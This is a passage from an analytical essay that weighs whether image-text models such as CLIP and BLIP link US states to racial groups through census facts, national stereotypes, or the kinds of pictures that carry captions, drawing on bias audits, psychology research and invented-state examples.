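
Because the four image shares always add up to 100 percent, CLIP's four correlations are not four independent pieces of evidence for the population view. A model could respond only to a state's Black share and divide the rest of the list equally among the other groups. If three states are 10, 20 and 40 percent Black, and the model's Black image shares are exactly right, its White image shares will be 30, 26.7 and 20 percent. If the same states are 80, 70 and 50 percent White, these image shares correlate perfectly with the census, even though the model has no information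 about White residents. Real states also differ in their Asian and Latina/o shares, which would weaken this effect but might not remove it.

The census shares also depend on whether Hispanic residents can count as White. In 2019, about 82 percent of New Mexico's residents were White if the count includes people of Hispanic origin, and about 37 percent if it doesn't. The first figure is higher than the national share counted the same way, and the second is much lower. The choice therefore changes the state's position in the correlation as well as its percentage, and Wolfe and Caliskan leave unclear which count they used. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the racial and ethnic categories in labor statistics also overlap, so the shares for one occupation can add up to more than 100 percent.

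The four groups in the face database leave out American Indians and Alaska Natives, who make up about 16 percent of Alaska's population, as well as Native Hawaiians. There is also no separate group for people of more than one race, who make up about a quarter of Hawaii's population. Depending on how researchers count these residents, the four groups' census shares may add up to well under 100 percent, while their image shares always add up to 100 percent.

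Latina/o identity is also hard to read from a face. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had two members of their team and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model classify the same 300 generated portraits by apparent race. Agreement on the Hispanic category was only 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were over whether someone was Hispanic or White. In another of Wolfe and Caliskan's experiments, when BLIP's captions mentioned a Latina/o person's race, they described the person as Asian or Black.

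A model could encode accurate information about the number of Latina/o people in Texas and still rank the wrong portraits highest. Such errors would usually lower the correlation with the census, which makes CLIP's 0.81 for Latina/o faces impressive, but the balanced pool and the linked shares limit what that figure can establish.

### Image generators against official statistics

Image generators allow a more direct test of whether models match the population's actual percentages. They create each picture from a written prompt, so the test doesn't require a balanced pool of portraits. Researchers can generate many pictures from the same prompt, classify the people in them and compare the proportions with official figures. Recent studies of this kind generally find that generators reproduce some differences between groups correctly but get the percentages badly wrong.

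Midjourney mostly depicted women in occupations where most workers are women, but it did so far too rarely. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), gender-neutral prompts for 67 occupations produced men 73.9 percent of the time. When the prompt named the occupation, Midjourney depicted a woman for only eleven of the 67. Official figures exist for eight of those eleven, and women are the majority of workers in seven of them.

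Gupta and Brown (*Newer Is Not Fairer*, 2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. Compared with labor statistics, women's share was too low by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in SD 3 Medium. The gap grew over the first three versions and shrank in the last. Newer versions aren't necessarily trained on more data, so this doesn't contradict the ordering of CLIP, BLIP and SLIP, but it makes it harder to assume that models approach the official figures as they develop.

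Gupta and Brown also had trouble choosing the right figure for comparison. About 29 percent of janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with about 89 percent of maids and housekeeping cleaners. For the prompt "cleaner", they used a weighted average of 46 percent. The versions of Stable Diffusion showed women in only 8 to 20 percent of these pictures, which is below all three figures. If the result had been less extreme, the choice of category could have determined whether the model seemed to over-represent or under-represent women.

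The reference population matters just as much. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares neutral faces from eight generators with the world population. Three of them produced White faces more than 80 percent of the time, although only about 11 percent of the world's people are White. The same output would look much less extreme compared with the United States, where about 60 percent of residents are non-Hispanic White. For a phrase about someone who lives in Mississippi, the relevant population is at least clear.

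The audit by Mucher and colleagues is the closest recent counterpart to the state experiment. They tested three generators on 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames, using prompts such as "A person from Baltimore" and producing 100 pictures per prompt. They used Gemini to classify each person's apparent race, then compared the results with census data using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. For the invented state of Jefferson, the distance between CLIP's image shares and the census shares would be 0.34, so 34 percent of the top-ranked faces would have to change group to match the population.

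For the prompts about places, the average distance was 0.30 for Flux Schnell, 0.33 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. By comparison, a generator that split its pictures equally among Asian, Black, Latina/o and White people would be at a distance of about 0.38 from the US population as a whole. This comparison is rough because Mucher and colleagues chose places where particular groups are well represented. They also used fast, inexpensive versions of the generators, and the distances are less reliable because Gemini tends to classify White-looking faces as Hispanic.

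All three generators produced too few Black people overall. Imagen fell short of the official share for every prompt where that share was above 5 percent, and its largest shortfalls were for places and surnames that were more than 40 percent Black. The image-text models in the 2022 experiment generally returned too many Black faces. The systems differ in too many ways for this contrast to show the cause, but it is what one would expect if the 2022 surplus came largely from a pool in which a quarter of the faces were Black.

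## The view that the models have learned national stereotypes

On the stereotype view, the models learned states' racial reputations from captions, so a model's ranking for a state shows how people across the country imagine its residents. For example, people who have never been to Mississippi may think of it as a Black state without knowing what percentage of its residents are Black. The model's ranking would often agree with the census, because most reputations have some basis in fact, but it would match the reputation where the two differed.

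Wolfe and Caliskan relied on this view when they suggested that a state's reputation as a Black state strengthens its White residents' bias. They supported their account with psychological research on whom people see as American and with further tests of whether the models make the same associations as people.

### Who counts as American

The title of the 2022 paper alludes to *American = White?* (2005), in which the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji reported six studies. According to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, 135 students in one part of the research rated ethnic groups from 1 ("not at all American") to 7 ("absolutely American"). Although the students were told to think of US citizens who were born and lived in the country, they rated White Americans as more American than Black Americans, and Black Americans as more American than Asian Americans.

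In other studies in the series, which used IATs, participants found it easier to pair American symbols and landmarks with White faces than with Asian faces. They also found it easier to pair American symbols with the names of White Europeans than with the names of African Americans or Asian Americans. Knowledge of the US population can't easily explain this last result, because the Europeans weren't American.

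*Who is American?* (Morehouse, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the responses of 666,623 people from 2007 to 2023 and found the same association. On the implicit measure, the effect size (Cohen's d, in standard deviations) was 0.50 overall, 0.86 among White respondents and 0.02 among East Asian respondents. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The stereotype is therefore widespread but not universal. It weakened over the period by 41 percent on the implicit measure and 47 percent on the explicit one.

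Morehouse's dissertation, *Stereotypes that Dumbfound* (2025), distinguishes stereotypes that are accurate for groups from those that aren't. "Surgeon = male" reflects a real difference in who does the job, but Morehouse argues that "American = White" is inaccurate because all Americans are American regardless of ancestry. Most Americans are White, however, so a model that returned mainly White faces for the phrase "an American" could have learned that fact. It would still be an error for a model to treat an Asian American as less American than a White American. Tests of the stereotype view therefore need to start from the face and check whether the model connects it with America.

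### The fear of losing the default position

The link between reputation and bias comes from *No Longer "All-American"?* (Danbold and Huo, 2014), which defined prototypicality threat as a group's potential loss of its standing as most representative of a wider category. In the paper's first study, 182 White American adults rated, from 1 to 7, how well four ethnic groups represented the country's values and ideals. White Americans averaged 5.92, African Americans 4.73, Asian Americans 4.37 and Latino Americans 4.19.

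Participants who expected a steeper decline reported more prototypicality threat (r = 0.25), and those who felt more threatened were much more likely to want other groups to assimilate (r = 0.67). This threat helped explain the link between expected decline and support for assimilation, even after Danbold and Huo controlled for worries about resources and conflicting values, but it added only about two percentage points to the explained variance. Among participants who thought all four groups represented America equally well, expecting a decline made little difference to how threatened they felt.

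The second study was an experiment with 88 White adults. Some saw a projection in which White people lost their majority, and others saw one in which they kept it. The first group scored higher on prototypicality threat (4.91 against 4.26 out of 7) and lower on support for diversity (5.15 against 5.67). The difference in support was only just significant (p = 0.05).

Neither study measured implicit bias or compared states. Participants were thinking about the whole country's future and reacting to an expected change, whereas a state's reputation may have been the same for generations. Danbold and Huo tried to exclude residents of cities with a long history of immigration from the experiment, reasoning that people used to diversity were probably no longer affected by such changes. The same reasoning might apply to Mississippi, which still had a Black majority in the 1930 census.

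Later work complicates the connection. Danbold and Huo (2022) found that dominant groups were surprisingly tolerant of social change as long as they expected other groups to assimilate. Morehouse and colleagues found that the association between American and White was weaker in metropolitan areas with more Asian residents. A simple threat account would predict the opposite, although this finding concerns a different group and a different test from the race IAT. Prototypicality threat could still explain the state correlations, but the psychological studies don't show that a state's reputation raises its White residents' bias.

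### "We", "they" and the immigrant

Wolfe and Caliskan adapted two of Devos and Banaji's studies to the models, using the same portraits as in the state experiment. The first test compares faces with eight words for an in-group, such as "we", "our" and "familiar", and eight for an out-group, such as "they", "theirs" and "other". A face's score is its average cosine similarity to the first set minus its average similarity to the second. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

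d = (mean score of White faces − mean score of comparison faces) / standard deviation

For example, if White faces average 0.012, Asian faces average 0.007, and the standard deviation is 0.010, then d is 0.5. Human results depend on who takes the test, because people more easily pair "we" words with faces from their own ethnic group. A model has no ethnic group, so any preference presumably comes from its training data.

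The second test uses single phrases based on the three traits that Devos and Banaji's participants considered most central to being American: being patriotic, being born in the country and treating everyone equally. For birthplace, Wolfe and Caliskan used the opposite, "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America". In the table, a positive figure means White faces are closer to the phrase, or to the "we" words, than the comparison group's faces are.

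| Test | Model | White vs. Asian | White vs. Black | White vs. Latina/o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" rather than "they" | CLIP | 0.46 | −0.01* | 0.45 |
| | BLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | SLIP | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Patriotic | CLIP | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| | BLIP | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| | SLIP | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.15* |
| Immigrant to America | CLIP | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| | BLIP | −1.03 | −1.50 | −1.38 |
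| | SLIP | −1.06 | 0.12* | −1.71 |
| Treats everyone equally | CLIP | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |
| | BLIP | −0.97 | −3.10 | −1.09 |
| | SLIP | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.05* |

\* Not statistically significant

All three models put White faces closer to "we" than Asian faces, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.64. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen White face would score higher than a randomly chosen Asian face about 63 to 67 percent of the time, which is a moderate tendency with a lot of overlap. CLIP shows no difference between White and Black faces, and SLIP puts Latina/o faces closer to "we" than White faces.

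The patriotism results fit the stereotype view best. Every figure is positive, although one isn't significant, and the census doesn't measure patriotism. The immigrant results are weaker evidence because they partly match real differences. In 2019, more than half of Asian Americans and about a third of Latina/o Americans were immigrants, compared with about a tenth of Black Americans and fewer than one in twenty non-Hispanic White Americans. CLIP's large effects for Asian and Latina/o faces and small effect for Black faces fit those shares reasonably well, but BLIP's results don't, because its largest effect is for Black faces.

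CLIP and BLIP associated the phrase "a photo of someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" more strongly with the other groups than with White people, which matches how Devos and Banaji's participants tended to see these groups. SLIP associated it more strongly with White faces than with Asian or Black faces. But if captions mention race mainly when the person isn't White, the word "races" alone could bring the phrase closer to Asian, Black and Latina/o faces, regardless of which groups the model associates with fairness. That might help to explain BLIP's large figure of −3.10, at which the White and Black scores would barely overlap.

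### BLIP's answers and captions

Some versions of BLIP can describe a picture or answer questions about it, so Wolfe and Caliskan could test the model's associations more directly. For every portrait, they asked it "Is this person an American?" and then "What state does this person live in?" They also had it caption each portrait at five settings that controlled how many of the likely next words it could choose from.

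| BLIP's output | Asian | Black | Latina/o | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called American (%) | 2.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 | 96.7 |
| Most common "states" (%) | China 53.2, California 33.9 | South Carolina 46.7, New York 46.7 | California 63.9, New York 26.9 | New York 65.0, Ohio 29.0 |
| Captions mentioning race (%) | 12.8–36.7 | 2.0–18.3 | Only when BLIP described the person as Asian or Black | 0 |

The face database recruited only in the United States, where most Asian residents are citizens, so a "yes" rate of 2.8 percent for Asian faces must be far too low. A model that had learned only the makeup of the US population would not be expected to separate Asian residents from White ones this sharply.

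"State" can also mean a country, so "China" makes sense as an answer. But BLIP answered with an American state for all White faces and for more than 97 percent of non-Asian faces overall. It named California or New York for about 91 percent of Latina/o faces, yet it labeled only 61.1 percent of them American. Wolfe and Caliskan inferred that the model associates being American with more than living in the United States. But the second question assumes that the person lives in some state, which may have led BLIP to name one even for people it would otherwise have placed abroad.

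The states BLIP named don't clearly support either view. California has more Asian and Latina/o residents than any other state, so it is a sensible guess for both groups. South Carolina is harder to explain, since only about 3 percent of Black Americans live there and several states have a larger Black share of their population. BLIP may have associated South Carolina with Black people because of the state's reputation, or it may have defaulted to a few common answers, as it seems to have done with New York.

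BLIP's captions show the same separation between Asian people and Americans. When they mentioned a Black person's race, they used "African American" 92.9 percent of the time. They described Asian people as "Asian" but never as "Asian American", and they called some Asian and Latina women "oriental". They sometimes described Black people as having afros or dreadlocks that weren't in the portraits, which is good evidence of stereotyping.

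BLIP's answers resemble a common experience among Asian Americans. *Where are you really from* (2026), a survey report from the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, found that over half of Asian Americans regularly report being treated as foreigners. The report describes this treatment as uniquely prevalent among Asian Americans, and being born and raised in the country does not protect them from it.

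### Lighter skin for "an American person"

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested an image generator guided by CLIP. The program started with one of the portraits and changed it step by step to make it more similar to the phrase "an American person". They measured the brightness of a small square on the forehead as a rough indicator of skin tone. At its peak, brightness had risen by 35 percent in portraits of Black people, 20.4 percent for Latina/o people, 15.7 percent for White people and 13 percent for Asian people. After about 80 steps, the program began adding American flags and bald eagles.

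The increase for Black faces fits the association between "American" and "White", but darker skin also has more room to brighten. White faces also became lighter, by more than Asian faces did, so some of the change may be unrelated to race. Running the same procedure with "a person" or "a Canadian person" would have helped to separate the effect of the word "American" from any general tendency of the generator to lighten faces, but Wolfe and Caliskan report no such comparison.

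### Which population would the model have learned?

The pictures given to BLIP did not indicate where the database recruited its volunteers. Each showed a face against a white background and could have come from any country, so the US population may be the wrong standard for judging BLIP's answers. Less than one percent of the world's Asian people live in the United States. A model that relied only on a person's race and accurate world demographics should answer "no" for almost every Asian face.

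It should also answer "no" for White faces, because only about a fifth of the world's White people are American. BLIP answered "yes" for 96.7 percent of the White faces. Neither population therefore explains its answers for both groups, because the Asian figure is far too low for the US population and the White figure is far too high for the world population.

A model could still produce this pattern without having learned a stereotype about who is truly American, if the mixture of people in its training pictures were weighted toward the United States. Suppose 60 percent of the White people and 30 percent of the Asian people in those pictures are American. A model that always gives the more likely answer would answer "yes" for every White face and "no" for every Asian one, so the gap of 97 to 3 could exaggerate a much smaller difference in the data. BLIP's answers are strong evidence against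 the idea that the models learned only who lives where, but they don't show that the models learned stereotypes instead.

### White as the unmentioned default

Linguists call a category unmarked when speakers take it for granted and mention only departures from it. "Lion" can refer to the species or the male, while "lioness" marks the animal as female. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP shows a similar pattern for race. They used FairFace, a large collection of faces labeled by crowdworkers, and compared how well each picture matched "a photo of a person" and a version that named a race or ethnicity. The plain label was the better match for 47.9 percent of White faces, less than 17 percent of faces from any other group, and less than 1.5 percent of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces.

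Faces that mix two groups provide another test. Psychologists use the term hypodescent for the tendency to assign people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, used a generator to turn portraits of Asian, Black and Latina/o people gradually into portraits of White people of the same gender. They made 1,000 sequences of 21 images for each combination, then checked whether CLIP matched the middle image more closely with the minority label or with "White". The table gives the percentage matched with the minority label:

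| | Asian–White | Black–White | Latina/o–White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (%) | 89.1 | 69.7 | 75.8 |
| Men (%) | 47.2 | 53.8 | 45.2 |

CLIP clearly favored the minority label for women. For men, it did so only slightly for Black–White faces and not at all for the other two combinations. Research has found that people favor the minority label more strongly for men, so CLIP didn't simply reproduce the human pattern.

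The similarities behind these percentages suggest an explanation other than a learned racial hierarchy. As a face changed from Black to White, its similarity to the label "Black" fell steadily, but its similarity to "White" stayed almost constant and close to its similarity to "person". The result at the midpoint therefore depended on where the falling similarity to "Black" crossed the nearly constant similarity to "White". If captions rarely describe White people as White, the label would carry little information about faces, which would explain why the similarity to it barely changed.

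The same study also ran a test closer to the race IAT, using pleasant and unpleasant words. The more CLIP associated a Black–White image with "Black", the closer the image tended to be to words such as "grief" and "disaster" than to ones such as "love" and "peace". The correlation was 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. CLIP has therefore learned a prejudice as well as a default, and census figures can't explain the prejudice. But the test measures how CLIP evaluates faces, not which states it associates with them.

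### Matching faces with countries

*Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) extended the question to other countries and newer models. It compared FairFace pictures with phrases such as "A person from China" and recorded which country each of four models ranked highest. BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, ranked the United States highest for 67 percent of White faces and the Democratic Republic of Congo highest for 80 percent of Black faces. The top-ranked countries were more evenly distributed for another model, LaCLIP.

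BLIP-2's choice for Black faces, the Democratic Republic of Congo, doesn't follow population figures, since Nigeria has about twice as many people. But the study can't repeat the test of who counts as American, because the candidate countries differed by group. The United States was listed only for White and Black faces, so East Asian faces couldn't be matched with it.

The matches also changed considerably when the researchers added an adjective. For White faces, BLIP-2's most common choice became Ukraine for "smart", the United Kingdom for "talented" and Germany for "creative", but remained the United States for "criminal". Some of these changes could reflect stereotypes about the countries, but they also show how much a conclusion about national associations can depend on a single word.

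### Job statistics and beliefs about jobs

Studies of language models have compared facts with beliefs more directly, because both official statistics and stereotype ratings exist for many jobs. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun, 2023) tested four models on sentences that mentioned two occupations and an ambiguous pronoun. If a doctor phones a nurse because "she" is late, for example, either person could be the late one. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation that fitted the stereotype for the pronoun's gender. Their choices matched people's perceptions of the jobs better than they matched the official statistics, and were more extreme than either.

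The closer match with perceptions supports the stereotype view, and it agrees with Garg and colleagues' earlier results for word embeddings. The exaggeration is weaker evidence, because forced choices can exaggerate real differences, as ranking portraits can. A model with perfectly accurate statistics that always chose the likelier person would pick the nurse every time for "she", even though some nurses are men and many doctors are women. But van der Linden and colleagues also found exaggerated differences between jobs in freely written profiles, so the question format can't fully explain the exaggeration.

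Researchers can ask people how female a job seems, then look at the jobs where the answers and the statistics disagree, but the 2022 paper has no such ratings for states.

### From American identity to the fifty states

The main reply to the stereotype view is that a bias about who is American doesn't show where the models' associations with individual states came from. Even a strong association between "American" and "White" would leave the correlation with the census unchanged if it raised the White image share equally in every state.

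The tests also gave conflicting results for Black people, the group that matters most for the IAT comparison. Wolfe and Caliskan compared White test takers' scores with Black image shares, but the clearest signs of exclusion in their other experiments concern Asian people. CLIP, whose Black image shares followed the census most closely, put Black and White faces equally close to "we" and showed only a small difference for "immigrant". BLIP treated Black faces more like outsiders, and its Black image shares had the higher correlation with White test takers' scores. That fits the stereotype view, but the comparison covers only two models. The versions of BLIP that answered questions and wrote captions also received different additional training from the version that ranked portraits for each state, which may not behave the same way.

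Defenders of the view can answer that it would be strange for a model to learn national stereotypes about identity but none about places. The stereotype about Americans also varies within the country. *Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates of implicit bias* (2025) found that the implicit association of White people with America and Asian people with foreignness predicted how counties voted on 18 ballot measures related to immigration. A model could learn such local differences from captions, but they would reflect what residents believe, not what the rest of the nation believes about them.

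Wolfe and Caliskan measured states' reputations using the models' own image shares, which assumes what the stereotype view needs to establish. An independent test would require asking people which groups they associate with states such as Mississippi or Ohio.

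## The view that the models have learned who is photographed and captioned

CLIP, BLIP and SLIP learned from captioned pictures. On the caption view, those pictures explain the image shares for Mississippi better than the state's population or reputation does. The pictures show only some of the residents, and which ones depends on what people choose to photograph and when they name the state in the caption.

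### What captions leave out

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports measurements of this gap in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". Phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as common as phrases for motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed over a thousand times as often as planes in the United States that year.

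Gordon and Van Durme's two reasons are that writers leave out what readers already know and write about what people find interesting, however rare it is. The same web text mentions brown hair only about one and a half times as often as red hair, which greatly overstates how common red hair is. A model that relied on these counts would get the order right but the proportions wrong, much as the image shares in the 2022 experiment did.

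Caption writers have the same habits. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who posts a picture of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. They estimate that in LAION-2B, a collection of over two billion image-text pairs, only 1.7 percent of captions count what is in the picture and only 0.1 percent describe where things are in relation to each other. Neither more data nor captions translated from other languages made CLIP-style models good at counting or describing positions. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to people leaving out the same things however many captions a researcher collects.

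Captions can link a state with a racial group without mentioning race, because the link depends on who appears in the pictures captioned with the state's name. A family in Ohio has little reason to write "Ohio" under a picture of a birthday party, since their friends know where they live. A newspaper, museum or tourist has more reason to name the state. Pictures captioned with a state's name may therefore over-represent whatever brings the state to outsiders' attention.

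### How a state's name could become tied to a group

Sport is one likely route. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* audited the collection that supplied most of BLIP's pictures and located about 200 million people in the images. Basketball, football and championships were among the topics most strongly associated with Black men, and ice hockey and auto racing were among those for White men. A model could therefore link different faces to a state known for college basketball and one known for ice hockey, even if their populations were the same.

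News pictures could have a similar effect. In the same collection, Black people's share of the pictures whose captions contained crime-related words was 51 percent higher than their share overall, while White people's share was 22 percent lower. Historical pictures could strengthen the link in states such as Mississippi and Alabama, where photographers documented the civil rights movement and archives have good reason to record the place. Gordon and Van Durme mention an extreme case involving historical records, in which Cyc, an AI system built from hand-entered facts, inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time.

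Tourism might have the opposite effect, or none, since many travel pictures show only scenery. Of the LAION pictures whose captions name the United States, 36 percent include a person whose gender the audit's classifier could label. For China, the figure is 24 percent. India and the United States each have slightly more than 600,000 such pictures, although India has about four times as many people. The collection's English captions help explain this. The counts don't show which Americans appear, but they do show that a place's presence in the data can be far out of proportion to its population.

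Reporting bias alone doesn't determine which group will appear too often. A Black mayor might be more newsworthy in Vermont than in Mississippi. If captions mostly recorded such exceptions, Black image shares would be inflated in the states with the fewest Black residents, and CLIP's correlation of 0.90 with the census would be hard to explain. For the caption view to hold, the selection of pictures must distort the groups' population shares without reversing the differences between states.

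### A thousand photographs of Jefferson

Jefferson, the invented state from the earlier example, is 30 percent Black. Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 pictures captioned with its name, each showing one person:

| Subject | Pictures | Pictures of Black people | Black share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 350 | 105 | 30 |
| Sport | 250 | 150 | 60 |
| News and politics | 150 | 60 | 40 |
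| History | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Tourism | 150 | 30 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **420** | **42** |

The everyday pictures of Jefferson match its population exactly, but 42 percent of the people across all the pictures are Black, mostly because of the pictures of sport and history. This could happen even if every caption were true and nobody who took or captioned a picture believed anything false about Jefferson.

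The next table adds four more invented states. Lincoln has the same Black census share as Jefferson, but it is known mainly for its lakes and ice hockey team.

| State | Census share (%) | Black share of captioned pictures (%) | White test takers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Monroe | 15 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Madison | 20 | 34 | 0.39 |
| Lincoln | 30 | 29 | 0.38 |
| Jefferson | 30 | 42 | 0.42 |

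Ranking can distort image shares, but if we assume for simplicity that a model's Black image share equals the share in the captioned pictures, it correlates at 0.86 with the census and 0.65 with the bias scores. The census correlates with the bias scores at 0.63. For CLIP, the corresponding figures are 0.90, 0.64 and 0.60. A model that learned only from captioned pictures could therefore correlate with both the census and the bias scores, and slightly more strongly with the bias scores than the census does.

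These numbers are invented, and in real states the link between pictures and scores would need a cause, such as history. Segregation could have left Jefferson with both a large archive of civil rights photographs and higher scores among its White residents today. The model would then match the scores because of the state's past, even if none of the caption writers shared the residents' associations.

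### From caption counts to model associations

Researchers have found some of the models' associations in the captions. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a procedure very similar to the one for the states. They compared 374 words with faces from FairFace, then examined the 100 faces that each of four CLIP models ranked highest. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, Middle Eastern faces were about one standard deviation closer to "terrorist" than other faces.

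To look for the source of such associations, Hamidieh and colleagues searched the smaller LAION-400M for captions that contained both a job title and a gendered pronoun. The pronouns were female in 69 percent of the 18,742 captions with "nurse", 72 percent of the 6,917 with "maid" and 26 percent of the 11,939 with "CEO". These shares lean in the stereotypical direction, but the share for maids is below the 89 percent in American labor statistics. Captions from other countries might explain the difference, as might phrases like "his maid", where the pronoun refers to someone else.

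This search covered only gender and jobs, so it can't explain the result for "terrorist". The LAION audit offers a partial explanation, because Middle Eastern people's share of the pictures with crime-related captions was about three times their share overall.

The audit also tested how well such counts predict a model's associations. For each of 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, it compared the balance of women and men in the accompanying pictures with how much closer CLIP placed the word to one gender than to the other. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which pictures of people the test used, so a linear fit based on the counts would account for 57 to 71 percent of the variation. This is the most direct evidence for the caption view, but it covers only gender. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough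 with people who weren't White.

### Same method, different data

If captions determine what a model associates with a group, changing the captions should change the associations even if the world and people's beliefs stay the same. The LAION audit describes a study in which Zahraa Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models of the same size trained on different data, LAION-400M. Both training sets have about 400 million image-text pairs, but the OpenCLIP models showed more gender bias and OpenAI's models showed more racial bias.

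In a much larger study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They ran 26 tests on each model to measure whether it associated one category more than another with pleasantness. The tests compared flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old. Each test produced an effect size, d, which was positive when the model's association matched the one usually found in people.

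A regression then estimated how d changed with the dataset, the amount of data, the model's architecture and its number of parameters. Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. The table shows how much higher d was for several families of datasets than for CC12M, a collection of 12 million pairs:

| Training data | Difference in d from CC12M |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.61 |
| CommonPool | 0.40 |
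| WebLI | 0.39 |
| DataComp | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's data for CLIP | 0.35 |
| LAION | 0.33 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.31 |

CC12M's creators replaced people's names with the word "person", which removed some clues to social groups and may be why its models showed less bias. DFN's figure was at the other extreme. Its creators used a neural network to choose which pairs to keep, to improve performance on standard tasks. Such a filter might favor conventional pairings of words and pictures, but the regression doesn't show whether it explains the high figure.

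Filtering also complicates the 2022 comparison between BLIP and CLIP. LAION's creators used CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and text seemed mismatched, and BLIP was trained on the rest. If CLIP already associated Mississippi with Black faces, pictures of White people captioned with the state's name might have been slightly less likely to pass the filter. BLIP's agreement with CLIP is therefore not fully independent evidence about the world or what people believe.

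The 131-model comparison is strong evidence that data matter, but weaker evidence about race and places. The regression combined tests of flowers and weapons with tests of social groups, so a higher d could partly mean that a model had learned harmless associations better. None of the tests involved a place name, and when they compared faces with words, as the state experiment does, the average race effect was in the opposite direction to the usual human pattern.

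They also measured associations in the embeddings rather than the makeup of a ranked list. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in the embeddings and bias in the retrieved pictures or texts, across 114 analyses of three models. A change in the training data that altered a state's association with a group would therefore probably alter its image share too.

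### Impressions that people share

Captions can pass on beliefs as well as facts, and widely shared beliefs should appear in them more consistently. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 43 CLIP models and 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on each of 34 attributes, from visible ones such as age to impressions such as trustworthiness. For each attribute, the researchers correlated the average human ratings with each model's associations. The prompts began "a photo of someone who", as in the state experiment.

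The more the raters agreed with each other about an attribute, the more closely the models' associations matched their ratings. The correlation between rater agreement and model-human similarity was 0.73 for OpenAI's models, 0.76 for models given extra training on faces, and 0.72 for a group trained on different amounts of LAION data. In a regression on 27 models from the last group, a 0.1 increase in rater agreement went with an increase of about 0.11 in similarity. Increasing the dataset from 80 million to 2.3 billion pairs added only about 0.08.

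The extra data mattered most for some of the subtler impressions. The average correlation for trustworthiness rose from −0.06 with 80 million pairs to 0.04 with about 400 million and 0.36 with 2.3 billion. The amount of data had no significant effect in the 131-model comparison, but that study looked at the strength of associations across many sources, while Wolfe and colleagues measured similarity to human ratings and took their datasets from one family of web collections. Both results could be true if more data from the same kind of source helps a model reproduce what its captions contain.

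Racial attributes were an important exception. With 2.3 billion pairs, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.82 for both "Asian" and "Hispanic", but 0.41 for "Black" and 0.00 for "White". Given how much the raters agreed with each other, the correlations for "Black" and "White" would be expected to be higher. The result for "White" fits reporting bias and CLIP's tendency to treat White as the unmentioned default.

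That explanation works less well for "Black", since captions seem to mention the race of Black people more often. Part of the problem might be that the word also names a color. Kamath and colleagues found "black" in 3.2 percent of LAION captions and "white" in 3 percent, and many of those captions describe things like shoes. State names don't have this ambiguity, so CLIP could learn to link Mississippi with Black faces even if it linked those faces only weakly with the word "Black".

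The study of impressions also supports the stereotype view, because a widely shared belief about a state could shape its captions just as a widely shared impression of a face does. But people can also agree because they observe the same fact. For example, the raters presumably agreed about who looked happy because the faces were smiling.

### What the caption view predicts

The main difficulty with the caption view is that it is compatible with both of its rivals. A model learns the population if its pictures are a fair sample of residents, and it learns a stereotype if people choose or caption the pictures according to one. The view must be true in a weak sense, since image-text models have no other source, but this doesn't explain the correlations. It is a real alternative only if the supply of pictures affects image shares in ways that neither the population nor people's beliefs would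 predict.

For example, Jefferson and Lincoln have the same Black census share, so on the population view their Black image shares should be similar if the rest of their populations are too. On the caption view, Jefferson's should be higher. The stereotype view could also explain that difference if people think of Jefferson as the Black state, so a decisive test would compare two states with similar populations and reputations but different kinds of pictures. If the caption view is right, a count of the captioned faces should predict which state has the higher Black image share.

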